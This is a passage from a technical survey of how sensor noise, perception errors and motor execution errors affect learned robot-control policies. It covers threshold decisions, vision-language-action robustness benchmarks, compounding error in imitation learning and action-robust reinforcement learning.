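The first-order rule holds only for errors so small that the policy is nearly linear over their range. It fails for a policy that rounds its inputs, because the output then changes in jumps. It is also of little use when a motor is already at its limit, because extra torque requested in error has no effect.

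*Biomechanic Posture Stabilisation via Iterative Training of Multi-policy Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Hossny and Iskander, 2020) tested an agent that used 22 leg muscles to keep a simulated human body upright, adding increasing amounts of noise to its inputs. The agent remained stable when the noise had a standard deviation of 1.15° on angles and 2 cm on positions. Doubling the noise cut its standing time to about 25 seconds, and doubling it again cut it to about 10. The standard deviation was the same number for every input regardless of unit, so 0.02 meant 0.02 radians (1.15°), 2 cm, and 2 percent of a muscle's full activation. The test therefore can't show which of the 169 inputs caused the falls.

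Steep slopes can come from the way reinforcement learning builds a policy. Many methods train a second network, the critic, to estimate $Q(s,a)$, the total future reward after action $a$ in state $s$, and then train the policy to choose the action with the highest estimate. At that action, $a^*$, the slope of $Q$ with respect to the action is zero. It must still be zero after the state changes slightly and the best action moves with it, which for one state variable and one command gives

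$$\frac{da^*}{ds} = -\frac{\partial^2 Q/\partial a\,\partial s}{\partial^2 Q/\partial a^2}.$$

*Stabilizing the Q-Gradient Field for Policy Smoothness in Actor-Critic Methods* (2026) derives the general form of this result. For example, if $Q = -\tfrac{1}{2}ca^2 + msa$, the best action is $a = (m/c)s$. With $m = 2$ and $c = 1$, a state error of 0.1 moves the action by 0.2. With $c = 0.1$, the peak of $Q$ is flatter and the same error moves the action by 2. A flatter peak reduces the loss from an action error of a given size, but it also makes the action error larger, and the second effect is stronger. The loss from a state error $\epsilon$ is $m^2\epsilon^2/(2c)$, which is ten times higher when $c = 0.1$ than when $c = 1$.

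The critic is also only an estimate. According to *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing* (2026), its errors tend to produce policies with extreme outputs, which noisy sensors turn into jitter that can break the robot.

A policy with a Jacobian of zero would ignore both the noise and the information in its readings, so lower sensitivity is not always better. *Action-Increment-Constrained Policy Optimization for Smooth Online Adaptive Critic Flight Control* (2025) measured how strongly a learned flight controller reacted to its tracking errors, the gaps between the requested and actual motion. Two variants of the training method produced controllers that were more sensitive and followed the requested motion more accurately.

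### Choices near a threshold

Take a car that brakes when it measures an obstacle closer than 10 m. The obstacle is 9 m away, and the measurement noise is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 m. The car fails to brake if the noise exceeds +1 m, which happens with probability 0.16. In general, if the true value lies a distance $m$ from the threshold, one reading gives the wrong decision with probability

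$$P(\text{flip}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{m}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. At 9.9 m the probability is 46 percent, and at 7 m it is 0.1 percent. The same noise is therefore almost harmless in one place and close to a coin toss in another.

If the car takes five readings and brakes when any of them is below 10 m, it misses only when all five are too high. With independent errors, this happens with probability $0.159^5$, or about once in 10,000 times. If all five share the same error, the extra four don't help and the car still misses 16 percent of the time. The rule also makes needless braking more common. The table shows that at a true distance of 11 m, where the car should not brake yet, five readings with independent errors make it brake more often than not.

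| Readings and rule | Misses at 9 m | Brakes needlessly at 11 m |
|---|---|---|
| One reading | 16% | 16% |
| Any of five, independent errors | 0.01% | 58% |
| Any of five, correlation 0.5 | 1.5% | 41% |
| Any of five, identical errors | 16% | 16% |
| Average of five, independent errors | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| Average of five, correlation 0.5 | 9.8% | 9.8% |

Under the "any of five" rule, a miss is about 150 times as likely with a correlation of 0.5 as with independent failures. An engineer who multiplies failure probabilities without checking for correlation can underestimate the chance of a miss by that factor.

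The direction of an error matters as well as its size. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022), which links perception errors to collisions, groups distance errors that make a dangerous situation look safe with failures to detect the obstacle. It counts errors that make a safe situation look dangerous as false alarms.

A learned policy with discrete actions typically computes a score for each action and takes the highest, rather than using an explicit threshold like 10 m. Noise changes the decision when it makes another action's score the highest, which happens mostly in states where the top two scores are almost the same. If the scores are accurate, the change does little harm because both actions are about equally good. It is dangerous when the network gives two actions similar scores but one is in fact much worse.

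Some policies instead draw the action at random, using probabilities that a function called softmax computes from the scores. Noise then shifts the probabilities gradually. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) proves that if each score changes by at most $\epsilon$, no action's probability changes by more than $\lambda\epsilon/2$, where $\lambda$ sets how strongly the policy favours the best score. For a policy that balances a pole on a cart, with $\lambda = 4$, the largest measured ratio of probability change to score change was 1.9996, against a limit of 2. However, the theorem covers only errors in the scores, and the network that computes them may already have enlarged a small error in the observation.

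In *An Atari Model Zoo*, an early comparison of training methods, Such, Madhavan and colleagues (2018) tested agents that play Atari games by seeing the screen and picking joystick actions. They added increasing Gaussian noise to the screen images of agents trained with seven algorithms on 13 games. Agents trained to choose actions directly lost a smaller share of their score than agents trained to estimate the value of each action. But the value-based agents scored higher overall, which Such and colleagues treat as a confounding factor.

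In the game *Seaquest*, three of the direct methods settled on diving to the bottom and shooting fish until the submarine ran out of oxygen, while the value-based agents played in a more sophisticated way. A fixed routine like diving and shooting probably needs less information from the screen, so noise disrupts it less. This suggests that an agent can tolerate noise better because it has learned a poor strategy.

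### Why learned perception breaks the textbook model

The braking example uses the textbook noise model, in which each error is drawn independently from one fixed distribution. A thermal sensor error can come close to this, but the errors of a neural network that finds cars in camera images usually don't. *Learning Certifiably Robust Controllers Using Fragile Perception* (Sun, Musavi et al., 2022) describes the errors of such networks as heavily biased and dependent on the state. It models perception as a function that turns the true state $x$ into a perceived state $\hat x = s(x)$, so a car that returns to the same place in the same conditions gets the same error again.

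*Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues, 2020) lists reasons why perception errors depend on conditions. A distant car covers fewer pixels and returns fewer laser points. Several sensors cover some areas around the vehicle, while only one covers others. Dark surfaces can weaken a laser measurement, and low sun can blind a camera for as long as the vehicle drives towards it. Besides measuring a value inaccurately, the system may miss an object, report one that isn't there or mistake a pedestrian for a vehicle.

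Errors with lasting causes affect consecutive readings. Suppose a system checks for a car ahead ten times a second and detects it in 90 percent of frames. If misses are independent, the chance of missing the car in all ten frames of a given second is one in ten billion. If the system instead misses the car for one full second in every ten and detects it the rest of the time, the detection rate is still 90 percent, but a vehicle moving at 10 m per second travels 10 m during each second of missed detections.

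Piazzoni and colleagues tested the effect of such gaps on Apollo, an open-source driving system, in a simulator. In one scenario, the vehicle caught up with another car and followed it to a red light. They bypassed Apollo's perception, gave the driving software the true list of objects and randomly deleted the other car from it. A random process that switched between "detected" and "not detected" let them vary the overall detection rate and the average gap length separately. They argue that when the surroundings change quickly, losing track of an object for a long interval may matter more than the average error over the same time. Standard accuracy scores for object detection average over frames, so a system with scattered misses can score the same as one with long gaps.

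The effect of a perception error also depends on where it occurs. *The missing link* (2021), on safety arguments for automated driving, points out that missing a nearby vehicle may be hazardous, while missing a distant one may be harmless. It therefore analyses patterns of errors over several frames, such as misses within 20 m, instead of single frames. *PEM* (2023) adds that no perception score can suit every driving policy, because different driving styles have different perception requirements.

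### Camera noise in vision-language-action models

Learned perception can also fail badly on images unlike those in its training data. *StableVLA* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured this for five VLA models on LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated robot-arm tasks. LIBERO has four suites of ten tasks (Spatial, Object, Goal and Long), and the models attempted each task 50 times under every condition. The study degraded the camera images in up to 19 ways, including noise, blur and fog, at levels 3, 4 and 5 of a five-step severity scale. The table gives success rates on the Spatial suite under Gaussian noise, which changes the value of every pixel independently.

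| Model | No noise | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 80.0% | 50.2% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 92.6% | 90.4% | 89.2% | 67.8% |
| VLA-Adapter-Pro | 96.0% | 98.2% | 93.8% | 32.4% |
| π0.5 | 98.4% | 98.4% | 92.0% | 29.8% |
| StableVLA | 96.2% | 96.0% | 92.8% | 74.0% |

OpenVLA's success rate collapses between levels 3 and 4. OpenVLA-OFT, the same 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned with a later method, loses only about three percentage points up to level 4 and keeps most of its success at level 5. Model size cannot explain the difference, and Fu and colleagues did not test which part of the fine-tuning is responsible. Each success rate is based on 500 attempts, so differences of two or three percentage points may be due to chance.

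The same two models respond very differently to other kinds of damage. Each cell below gives the success rates at levels 3, 4 and 5, again on the Spatial suite.

| Damage to the image | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT |
|---|---|---|
| Shot noise (imitates photon noise) | 39.0 / 0.0 / 0.0 | 90.8 / 85.4 / 70.2 |
| Impulse noise (some pixels turn black or white) | 55.2 / 1.4 / 0.0 | 90.2 / 85.6 / 64.8 |
| Speckle noise (grows with brightness) | 61.0 / 26.0 / 2.8 | 92.4 / 90.0 / 84.4 |
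| Gaussian blur | 0.0 / 0.0 / 0.0 | 86.8 / 80.6 / 46.6 |
| Motion blur | 0.0 / 0.0 / 0.0 | 77.6 / 55.6 / 39.4 |
| Brightness | 78.4 / 73.8 / 62.8 | 93.8 / 94.2 / 92.4 |

OpenVLA fails completely at blur level 3 but keeps more than three-quarters of its normal success under the strongest change in brightness. Standard training recipes for VLA models include mild random colour changes, which may partly explain the difference.

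A gradual decline on one suite doesn't guarantee a gradual decline on another. On the Object suite, Gaussian noise lowered OpenVLA-OFT's success rate from 98.4 percent to 88.6, 56.4 and 21.2 percent as the noise increased. π0.5 was more robust than OpenVLA-OFT, with 98.0 percent at level 4 and 58.4 percent at level 5. VLA-Adapter-Pro succeeded in 97.2 percent of attempts at level 3 but in none at level 5, a failure that could not have been predicted from testing at level 3 alone.

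The results for StableVLA come from Fu and colleagues, who designed it. They traced much of the damage in VLA-Adapter to the projector, the small network that passes image features to the language model, and replaced it with one meant to suppress features that don't vary together with the rest.

They also tested three models on a real two-armed robot. In a pick-and-place task, digital noise cut π0.5's success rate from 100 to 37 percent and StableVLA's from 80 to 50. Oil on the camera lens cut each model's rate by 10 percentage points. As with the Atari agents, the model with the smaller drop is not always the one that succeeds more often. With oil on the lens, π0.5 still outperformed StableVLA in all four tasks, though by only one or two successes in ten attempts.

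### What a policy has learned to rely on

If a policy ignores an input, as most models in *LIBERO-RIG* seem to have ignored the reported hand position, that input's column in the Jacobian is zero and no amount of noise in it will change the policy's output. Engineers seldom choose how much a policy relies on each input. *Targeted Modality Dropout for Real-Robot Manipulation Robust to Intermittent Vision Loss* (2026) notes that training determines this implicitly, and that a policy that loses an input loses only what that input alone supplied.

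Removing inputs one at a time gives a rough measure of how much a model relies on each. *Let It Be Simple* (2026) did this with a small VLA model on LIBERO. Without the wrist camera, success fell from 85.2 to 53.2 percent on the Long suite but only from 96.4 to 92.2 percent on Spatial. Without the written instruction, success fell from 96.8 to 8.8 percent on the Goal suite, where every task starts from the same scene and only the instruction identifies the task.

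Without the arm's joint state as an input, the model matched recorded demonstrations as closely as before, because the camera images show where the arm is. But it failed when it had to control the arm. A test on recorded data can therefore make a necessary input look unnecessary.

A model may depend on one camera view even when another shows the same object. *Blackout vs. Freeze* (2026) made objects invisible to a simulated robot's wrist camera while the scene camera still showed them. Success fell to 2.7 percent for π0.5 and to zero for GR00T, another VLA model, and giving the models proprioception did not help. However, an invisible object is a much stranger input than a noisy one, so the result is better evidence of which view the models need than of how much noise they tolerate.

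Reliance on each input also shifts during a task. *IMPACT-VLA* (2026) divided attempts at 30 LIBERO tasks into phases and estimated each input's contribution with Shapley values, which average the effect of adding an input over all combinations of the others. In 25 of the tasks, the most important input changed at least once from one phase to the next. On the Spatial suite, the wrist camera's importance was clearest early on, and proprioception became more important later. Noise on the wrist camera would therefore probably do more damage at the start of an attempt than near the end, and an average over the whole attempt would hide that difference.

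Training can favour the input that is easiest to learn from. According to *When would Vision-Proprioception Policies Fail in Robotic Manipulation?* (2026), imitation learning comes to rely on proprioception because doing so reduces the training error quickly, and the policy then learns less from its cameras. *LIBERO-RIG* reports a different pattern, so the dominant input depends on the model and its training data.

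*Imitation Policies Learn a Proprioceptive Anchor* provides a formula for one such case. A person steers a robot arm towards an object, so the arm's own position already hints at where the object is. Let $V$ be the variance of the error in that hint and $s^2$ the variance of the noise in the measured object position. A learner that weights the two sources by their reliability keeps a fraction

$$\alpha = \frac{V}{V+s^2}$$

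of the sensitivity it would have had to an exact measurement. To measure $\alpha$, the study shifted the reported object position by 5 mm in each direction, at 200 moments before the grasp, and recorded how much the policy's command changed. It then compared the result with that of a policy trained on exact positions.

In a task with a nut whose starting position varied, policies trained with 12 mm of noise kept 23 percent of their normal sensitivity, while the standard statistical estimate had predicted 86 percent. That estimate was based on a typical error of about 30 mm in the hint, but the trained policies behaved as if the error were 6.5 mm. The formula gives 86 percent for a 30 mm error and 23 percent for a 6.5 mm error. Measuring $V$ at one noise level made it possible to predict $\alpha$ in ten further cases with an average error of 0.025, compared with 0.37 for the standard estimate.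 All the tests used simulated arms and artificial Gaussian noise.

A low $\alpha$ didn't protect the policies against a constant offset in the readings once the policies controlled the arm. During training the person steers towards the real object, so the arm's position is independent evidence of where the object is. A policy that steers by a shifted reading moves the arm towards the wrong place, and the arm's position then seems to be evidence that the object is there. In all 15 policies that passed the study's quality checks, the gripper's aim followed the offset more closely than $\alpha$ predicted, and in 8 of them it followed the offset fully.

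## When the executed action differs from the chosen one

If a motor moves a robot's hand 1 cm too far, the next observation shows where the hand ended up, and the policy can correct for it. Feedback corrects many execution errors this way, but it fails if the policy overreacts or reacts too late, and it can't help while the robot carries out several commands without a new observation. By contrast, a camera that places a cup 1 cm too far left can mislead the policy at every step, because the policy may have nothing better to compare the reading with.

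### Types of execution error

Suppose a hand is a distance $e$ from a cup, and at each step the policy commands a movement of $ke$ towards it. If the motors execute the command exactly, the distance after the step is $e' = (1-k)e$, so with $k = 0.5$ it halves at each step.

Random noise adds a new, independent error $n$ with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every movement. Without feedback, these errors add up to a typical error of $10\sigma$ after 100 movements. With feedback, each movement also corrects a fraction $k$ of the accumulated error, so the typical distance from the target settles at $\sigma/\sqrt{k(2-k)}$, which is $1.15\sigma$ for $k = 0.5$.

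A bias $b$ pushes every movement in the same direction, so the hand comes to rest where the correction cancels the push, at a distance of $b/k$ from the cup. With $b = 0.2$ cm and $k = 0.5$, it stays 0.4 cm away. The integral term of a PID controller can remove this offset.

Saturation limits how far or how hard the motor can move. Suppose the hand starts 10 cm from the target and tries to halve the distance at each step, but can move at most 3 cm per step. Its remaining distance will be 7, 4 and then 2 cm, instead of 5, 2.5 and 1.25 cm. The hand arrives late, but the delay does no harm here. An integral term makes saturation worse, because it keeps accumulating error while the motor is at its limit and then drives the hand past the target.

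A dead zone is a range of small commands that produce no movement, usually because of static friction. If the motor does not respond to commands below 0.2 cm, the hand stops once $ke$ falls below that value, up to 0.4 cm short of the cup. This error matters little for picking up a cup but can ruin a task such as pushing a plug into a socket.

Backlash, or play in the gears, reduces movement only when the joint changes direction. A half-metre arm driven by the ROBOTIS servo can lose about 2 mm of movement at the hand each time it reverses. A robot that always approaches its target from the same side largely avoids the problem, if nothing else pushes the joint across the gap.

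Delay makes the policy correct an error that has already changed. If each movement is $k$ times the distance one step earlier, the distance $e_t$ follows $e_{t+1} = e_t - k e_{t-1}$. With $k = 0.5$, a hand that starts at rest 10 cm from a cup moves to 5 cm, then to 0, and then 2.5 cm past the cup before it comes back. The loop is stable for any $k$ between 0 and 2 without the delay, but one step of delay lowers the upper limit to 1.

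A wrong control rate can look like a gain error. Suppose a policy that outputs speeds was trained at 20 decisions per second, but the robot's computer can make only 10. Each commanded speed then lasts twice as long, so the hand moves twice as far per decision.

### A gain error with feedback

If the motor scales every movement by $1+g$, the distance after one step becomes

$$e' = \left(1 - k(1+g)\right)e.$$

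The table shows the remaining distance to the target for a hand that starts 10 cm away, with accurate motors and with motors that move it 30 percent too far. A minus sign means the hand has passed the target.

| Step | $k=0.5$, accurate | $k=0.5$, 30% too far | $k=1.6$, accurate | $k=1.6$, 30% too far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 cm | 10 cm | 10 cm | 10 cm |
| 1 | 5.0 | 3.5 | −6.0 | −10.8 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 1.2 | 3.6 | 11.7 |
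| 3 | 1.3 | 0.4 | −2.2 | −12.6 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1.3 | 13.6 |

At $k = 0.5$, the error speeds up the approach. At $k = 1.6$, the same error multiplies the distance by −1.08 at each step, so the hand swings from side to side in ever larger movements. The loop is stable as long as $k(1+g)$ lies between 0 and 2. The cautious policy can therefore tolerate motors that move up to four times as far as commanded, while the aggressive one fails once they move 25 percent too far. Control engineers call this tolerance the gain margin, and Doyle showed in 1978 that a controller can be optimal in theory and still have almost no gain margin.

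A motor that is 30 percent too weak has the opposite effect. It slows the cautious policy, which now multiplies the distance by 0.65 at each step, and helps the aggressive one, whose factor becomes −0.12. Training in a simulator with weak motors can therefore produce an aggressive policy. If the simulated motors deliver only 62.5 percent of each commanded movement, $k = 1.6$ is ideal because it closes the whole distance in one step. On a robot with stronger motors, the same policy overshoots.

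### Relative and absolute commands

Many recent robot policies output a block of commands at once and take a new observation only after the robot has executed the whole block. Suppose a policy moves a robot's hand 30 cm to a cup by sending ten commands of "3 cm further", and the motors overshoot each command by 10 percent. The hand travels 33 cm, and the extra 3 cm is enough to knock over the cup. If the policy instead takes a new observation after five commands, the hand is at 16.5 cm, and the policy plans a second block for the remaining 13.5 cm. The hand travels 14.85 cm in that block, so the miss shrinks to 1.35 cm. The final miss is always 10 percent of the last block's planned length, which is a reason to keep blocks short near the target.

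Commands such as "3 cm further" are relative. An absolute command specifies a position, such as "go to 30 cm", which the joint controllers reach using their encoders. The table compares ten commands of each kind without camera feedback, assuming that the joint controllers otherwise reach the positions they receive.

| Execution error | Miss with relative commands | Miss with absolute commands |
|---|---|---|
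| Motor moves 10% too far | 3 cm | almost none |
| Bias of 0.2 cm per command | 2 cm | 0.2 cm |
| Random error of 0.2 cm per command | 0.63 cm (typical) | 0.2 cm (typical) |
| One command lost on the way | 3 cm | none, unless it is the last |

Relative commands accumulate errors because each movement starts from wherever the last one ended. An absolute command doesn't carry over earlier errors, but it depends on the controller's reading of the joint. In *LIBERO-RIG*, 2 cm of noise in that reading halved the success rate.

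Absolute commands also depend on a common coordinate system. Suppose the software has the wrong arm length and places every position 10 percent too far from the robot's base. A hand that should move 3 cm, to a point 60 cm from the base, ends up 6 cm off. With a relative command, the same 10 percent error would put the hand only 0.3 cm off. A mismatch between the camera's coordinates and the arm's also shifts every absolute command, but it does not harm relative commands if the hand and cup appear in the same image given to the policy.

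The effect of a relative command also depends on whether the software adds it to the measured angle or to the previous target. Suppose gravity makes a joint settle 0.5° below its target. If the software adds each increment to the measured angle, an upward increment of 0.5° only holds the joint where it is. If it adds increments to the previous target instead, the arm rises, but when something blocks the arm, the target keeps moving ahead of it, and the arm jumps forward once the obstacle is gone.

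Absolute commands are therefore better when a well-calibrated robot executes long blocks of commands between observations, and relative commands are better when the policy observes the result often and the robot's calibration is doubtful.

### Compounding error in imitation learning

So far we have assumed that the policy chooses a good action wherever the hand ends up. A policy trained by imitation has learned to do this only in situations like those in the demonstrations. If a motor error takes the robot outside those situations, the policy is more likely to choose a bad action, which can take the robot even further from them.

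Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, analysed how quickly such errors grow. Let a task last $T$ steps, let each step cost between 0 and 1, and let $J$ be the expected total cost. Suppose the learner's policy $\pi$ disagrees with the expert's policy $\pi^*$ with probability $\epsilon$, averaged over the states that the expert visits. Then

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon.$$

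The extra cost can grow with the square of $T$ because one mistake can affect every later step. The learner visits the same states as the expert until its first mistake, and the probability that it has made one by any given step is at most $T\epsilon$. In the worst case, it then incurs the full cost of 1 at every remaining step. The expected extra cost over $T$ steps is therefore at most $T \times T\epsilon = T^2\epsilon$.

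The average loss in this worst case is easy to compute exactly. As *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) explains, the first error comes at step $t$ with probability $\epsilon(1-\epsilon)^{t-1}$ and spoils the remaining $T-t+1$ steps. With one mistake per thousand decisions, a task of 100 steps loses 4.9 steps on average and a task of 200 steps loses 18.8, so doubling the length almost quadruples the loss.

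Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, point out that some problems really do show this quadratic growth, so a cleverer proof could not remove it. They also prove a better bound for a learner that has trained on the right states. Now let $\epsilon$ be the probability of disagreeing with the expert in the states that the learner itself visits, and let $u$ be the most that one wrong action can cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. Then

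$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\epsilon.$$

The proof compares a series of mixed runs. In the first run, the learner makes every decision. In the next, the expert makes the last decision, then the last two, and so on until the expert makes them all. Neighbouring runs differ in who makes one decision, and the expert makes every decision after it. The learner gets that decision wrong with an average probability of $\epsilon$, and a wrong decision adds at most $u$ to the loss. Adding up the $T$ differences gives $uT\epsilon$. If the expert needs three steps to recover from any mistake and the learner makes one mistake per thousand decisions, the expected loss is at most 0.3 steps in a task of 100 steps and 0.6 in a task of 200.

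Their training method, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), collects data from the states the learner itself reaches. It first trains a policy on ordinary demonstrations. It then runs that policy, records the states it reaches and asks the expert what to do in each one. It adds the answers to the earlier data, trains a new policy on everything, and repeats the cycle. Under certain assumptions about the training loss, a number of rounds roughly proportional to $uT$ is enough to produce a policy whose extra cost is close to $uT$ times the lowest error rate that any single policy could achieve on all the collected states. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) gives the same reason for training interactively, which is that the learner practises on the states it will meet in use.

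Whether this helps depends on $u$. If a hand drifts 1 cm off course, an expert can bring it back in a few steps, so $u$ is small. But no expert can undo dropping a glass, and that one mistake may ruin the rest of the task. In that case $u$ is of the order of $T$, and Ross and colleagues acknowledge that the advantage disappears. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves that no algorithm can avoid quadratic growth without further assumptions, such as the possibility of recovery, even when the learner can act for itself during training and the expert always does the same thing in the same state.

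Both bounds count the policy's own mistakes. Execution errors can also take the agent out of familiar states, even if the policy copies the expert perfectly on every demonstrated state. *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (2014) gives an early example, in which a simulated car learned to park. Raising the standard deviation of the actuator noise from 0.1 to 0.3 took the car beyond the states it had stored. This helped during training because the car found new ways into the garage, but a policy that no longer learns would have to handle such states without preparation. DAgger covers these states only if the motors in its practice runs have the same errors.

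It also matters whether a demonstration records the commanded distance or the distance travelled. Suppose a robot's motors move it 10 percent too far, and the person steering it has learned to command 27.3 cm to move it 30 cm. If the recording stores the command, the policy copies the person's compensation and works on that robot. If it stores the distance travelled, the policy commands 30 cm and the robot travels 33 cm.

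### Planning for the worst action

Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, treated execution errors as the work of an adversary who wants the agent to fail. They defined two versions of the Markov decision process. In the first, the adversary takes over with probability $\alpha$ at each step and carries out an action $\bar a$ of its own. In the second, it changes every action a little:

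$$\tilde a = (1-\alpha)\,a + \alpha\,\bar a.$$

They compare the first version to someone suddenly pushing the robot, and the second to a constant force, such as the added weight when a robot is heavier than expected.

The take-over version makes an agent avoid places where a single wrong action is disastrous. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty*, write the value of a state with $h$ marking the step and $\rho$ the probability of a take-over:

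$$V_h^*(s) = (1-\rho)\max_a Q_h^*(s,a) + \rho\min_b Q_h^*(s,b).$$

Suppose a robot can take a narrow ledge or a detour. On the ledge, the best action is worth 10 and the worst is worth −100. On the detour, they are worth 8 and 7. With perfect motors, the ledge is better. With $\rho = 0.1$, the ledge is worth $9 - 10 = -1$ and the detour is worth $7.2 + 0.7 = 7.9$. The agent's choice affects only the first term of the formula, so it can always take the best action and never needs to choose at random.

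Perturbing every action changes this, because the adversary's push now combines with the agent's choice. Suppose a drone must pass a pole on either side, and its score is its distance from the pole. Its command $a$ runs from −1 (far left) to 1 (far right), and $\alpha$ is 0.1. If the drone always goes right, the adversary pushes left and the score is $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$. Always going left gives the same result. If the drone chooses by coin toss, the adversary knows the policy but not the outcome, so it must guess. A push to the left lowers the score by 0.1 when the drone goes right and raises it by 0.1 when the drone goes left, so the average score is 0.9, which is higher than any fixed choice can achieve.

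Ordinary motor faults don't depend on predictions of what the agent will do, so being unpredictable doesn't help it. If execution errors follow a fixed probability distribution and the agent observes the true state, the problem is an ordinary Markov decision process with altered transition probabilities. Such a process always has an optimal policy that doesn't randomise.

Tessler and colleagues added an adversary to DDPG, a reinforcement learning method that outputs a single action for each state, so they searched only among non-random policies, even for the version that may need a random one. They tuned the settings on Hopper, a simulated one-legged body, with five training runs per setting, and tested the policies with body masses that had not occurred in training. The take-over version worked best with $\alpha$ between 0.1 and 0.15. Results for the perturbation version were erratic, and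 slight changes in the settings could alter them radically.

On most of the other MuJoCo bodies, both versions beat plain DDPG, even in tests without any disturbance. The improvement in undisturbed tests suggests that the adversary did more than prepare the policy for faulty motors. Tessler and colleagues think it may act as regularisation, a constraint that keeps a network from fitting its training too closely. Better exploration may also have helped, since on Hopper the take-over version outperformed the baseline even without the usual exploration noise. But on the inverted pendulum, the take-over version did worse than plain DDPG. Tessler and colleagues suggest that the settings tuned on Hopper may not have suited the task, or that the adversary was so strong that the agent never learned to balance the pole.

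These results are now mainly of historical interest because DDPG is an old baseline, but the two models remain in use. Liu and colleagues developed an algorithm for the take-over model, and they name actuator noise, limited power and actuator failure as possible causes of take-overs. Apart from logarithmic factors, the number of training episodes the algorithm needs grows at the same rate as the theoretical minimum for ordinary reinforcement learning, so planning for take-overs requires little extra data. This guarantee assumes a finite number of states and actions, so it does not cover a robot arm with continuous joint angles.

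*Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) adds a perturbation to every continuous action, limits the size of each component of the perturbation, and trains the policy against the most damaging perturbation within that limit. Outside robotics, *Neetyabhas* (2026) uses the perturbation version of the model to simulate public health policy, where the executed action differs from the chosen one because some people ignore a lockdown.

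### Learning with imperfect motors

Random noise during training is a milder test than an adversary. In *SafeExplorer*, Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robots with a separate recovery controller that takes over whenever the robot leaves a region marked as safe. In one experiment, they retrained the HalfCheetah runner with Gaussian noise added to every action, including the recovery controller's. The table gives the average and standard deviation over ten training runs.

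| Noise (standard deviation) | Reward | Falls during training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,609 ± 1,062 | 164 ± 211 |
| 0.05 | 4,212 ± 587 | 182 ± 267 |
| 0.10 | 2,813 ± 981 | 388 ± 329 |
| 0.20 | 1,863 ± 542 | 1,659 ± 1,807 |

The drop between noise levels 0 and 0.05 is about as large as chance alone would produce with ten runs, and Daneshmand and colleagues also attribute it to variation between runs. The drop at 0.10 is about four times the standard error, so it is probably real. The researchers call the result at 0.20 a collapse and explain that the noise was then about as large as the recovery controller's own actions. That controller stayed fixed throughout training, so it couldn't adapt. The experiment does not separate the noise's effect on the controller from its effect on the learning policy. It also gives little evidence about a policy that trained with accurate motors and encounters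 noise only afterwards.

A learning agent should find a constant bias easier than random noise, because it can learn to subtract it. Johannink, Bahl and colleagues (2018), in *Residual Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control*, tested this by adding a learned correction to the output of a hand-designed controller:

$$u = \pi_H(s_m) + \pi_\theta(s_m, s_o).$$

Here $\pi_H$ is the hand-designed part, which uses the robot's state $s_m$, and $\pi_\theta$ is the learned part, which also uses the state of the objects, $s_o$. The task was to insert a block between two standing blocks without tipping them over. In simulation, Johannink and colleagues added Gaussian noise to every command. They first varied its standard deviation from 0.01 to 0.1 with no bias, then held it at 0.05 and raised the bias from 0 to 0.2. The combined controller's return fell little when only the random noise increased. As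 the bias grew, its return stayed roughly constant, while the hand-designed controller's fell sharply.

The only execution error tested on a real Sawyer arm was a bias in the commands, and the combined controller still learned the task as the bias increased. The paper's best-known hardware result comes from a different test, in which the standing blocks were tilted. The combined controller succeeded in 15 of 20 attempts, compared with 2 of 20 for the hand-designed controller.

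The learned part trained with the bias present, so the experiment shows that training can compensate for a known, steady fault. Johannink and colleagues suggest that the method could help with sensor drift, but drift continues after training ends, so the correction would have to keep learning. An integral term in the controller can also cancel a constant bias without learning. The learned correction is more useful where friction and contact make the error depend on what the robot is touching.

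### Learned motor models

Instead of training on the real robot, engineers can teach the simulator how the motors misbehave. A simple simulator assumes that a motor delivers the requested torque at once. A real one responds late, and its torque depends on friction, on springs in the joint and on earlier commands. Writing an equation for each effect is laborious, so some researchers fit a neural network to recordings of the motor:

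$$\hat\tau_t = f\left(e_t, e_{t-1}, e_{t-2},\; \dot q_t, \dot q_{t-1}, \dot q_{t-2}\right).$$

Here $\hat\tau_t$ is the predicted torque, $e$ is the gap between the target and actual joint angles, and $\dot q$ is the joint's speed. The earlier values matter because one reading isn't enough to detect a delay. Two joints with the same angle and speed may deliver different torques if one has only just received its command.

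In *Learning agile and dynamic motor skills for legged robots*, Hwangbo and colleagues (2019) used this approach for ANYmal, a four-legged robot with springs in its joints. They recorded the joints in motion, trained the network to predict the measured torque, and placed the network inside the simulator. The walking policy then practised with simulated motors that lagged much as the real ones did, and it worked on the robot without further training.

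This method needs reliable torque measurements, which many robots can't provide. *Contact-UAN* instead uses motion data to find errors in a motor model. Motion data are easier to obtain but more ambiguous. If a real knee bends further than the simulated one, the cause may be a weak motor, a heavier leg or softer ground. A correction fitted to the wrong cause can fail on a different movement.

A learned motor model is also reliable only under conditions like those in its recordings. A network fitted to gentle walking has no data on jumps that need torques near the motor's limit, and one fitted to new gears becomes less accurate as the gears wear.

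## How feedback amplifies small errors

In a closed loop, an error in one reading can return to the policy through later readings and may shrink or grow as it does. How much it grows depends on the policy, the machine and its sensors, but training can change only the policy.

### Errors in a simple loop

Take the balancing robot from the section on rounding, whose lean $x_t$ grows by a factor of 1.5 at each step without control. Suppose its sensor reads $x_t + n_t$, where $n_t$ is the measurement error, and the policy corrects by $K$ times the reading:

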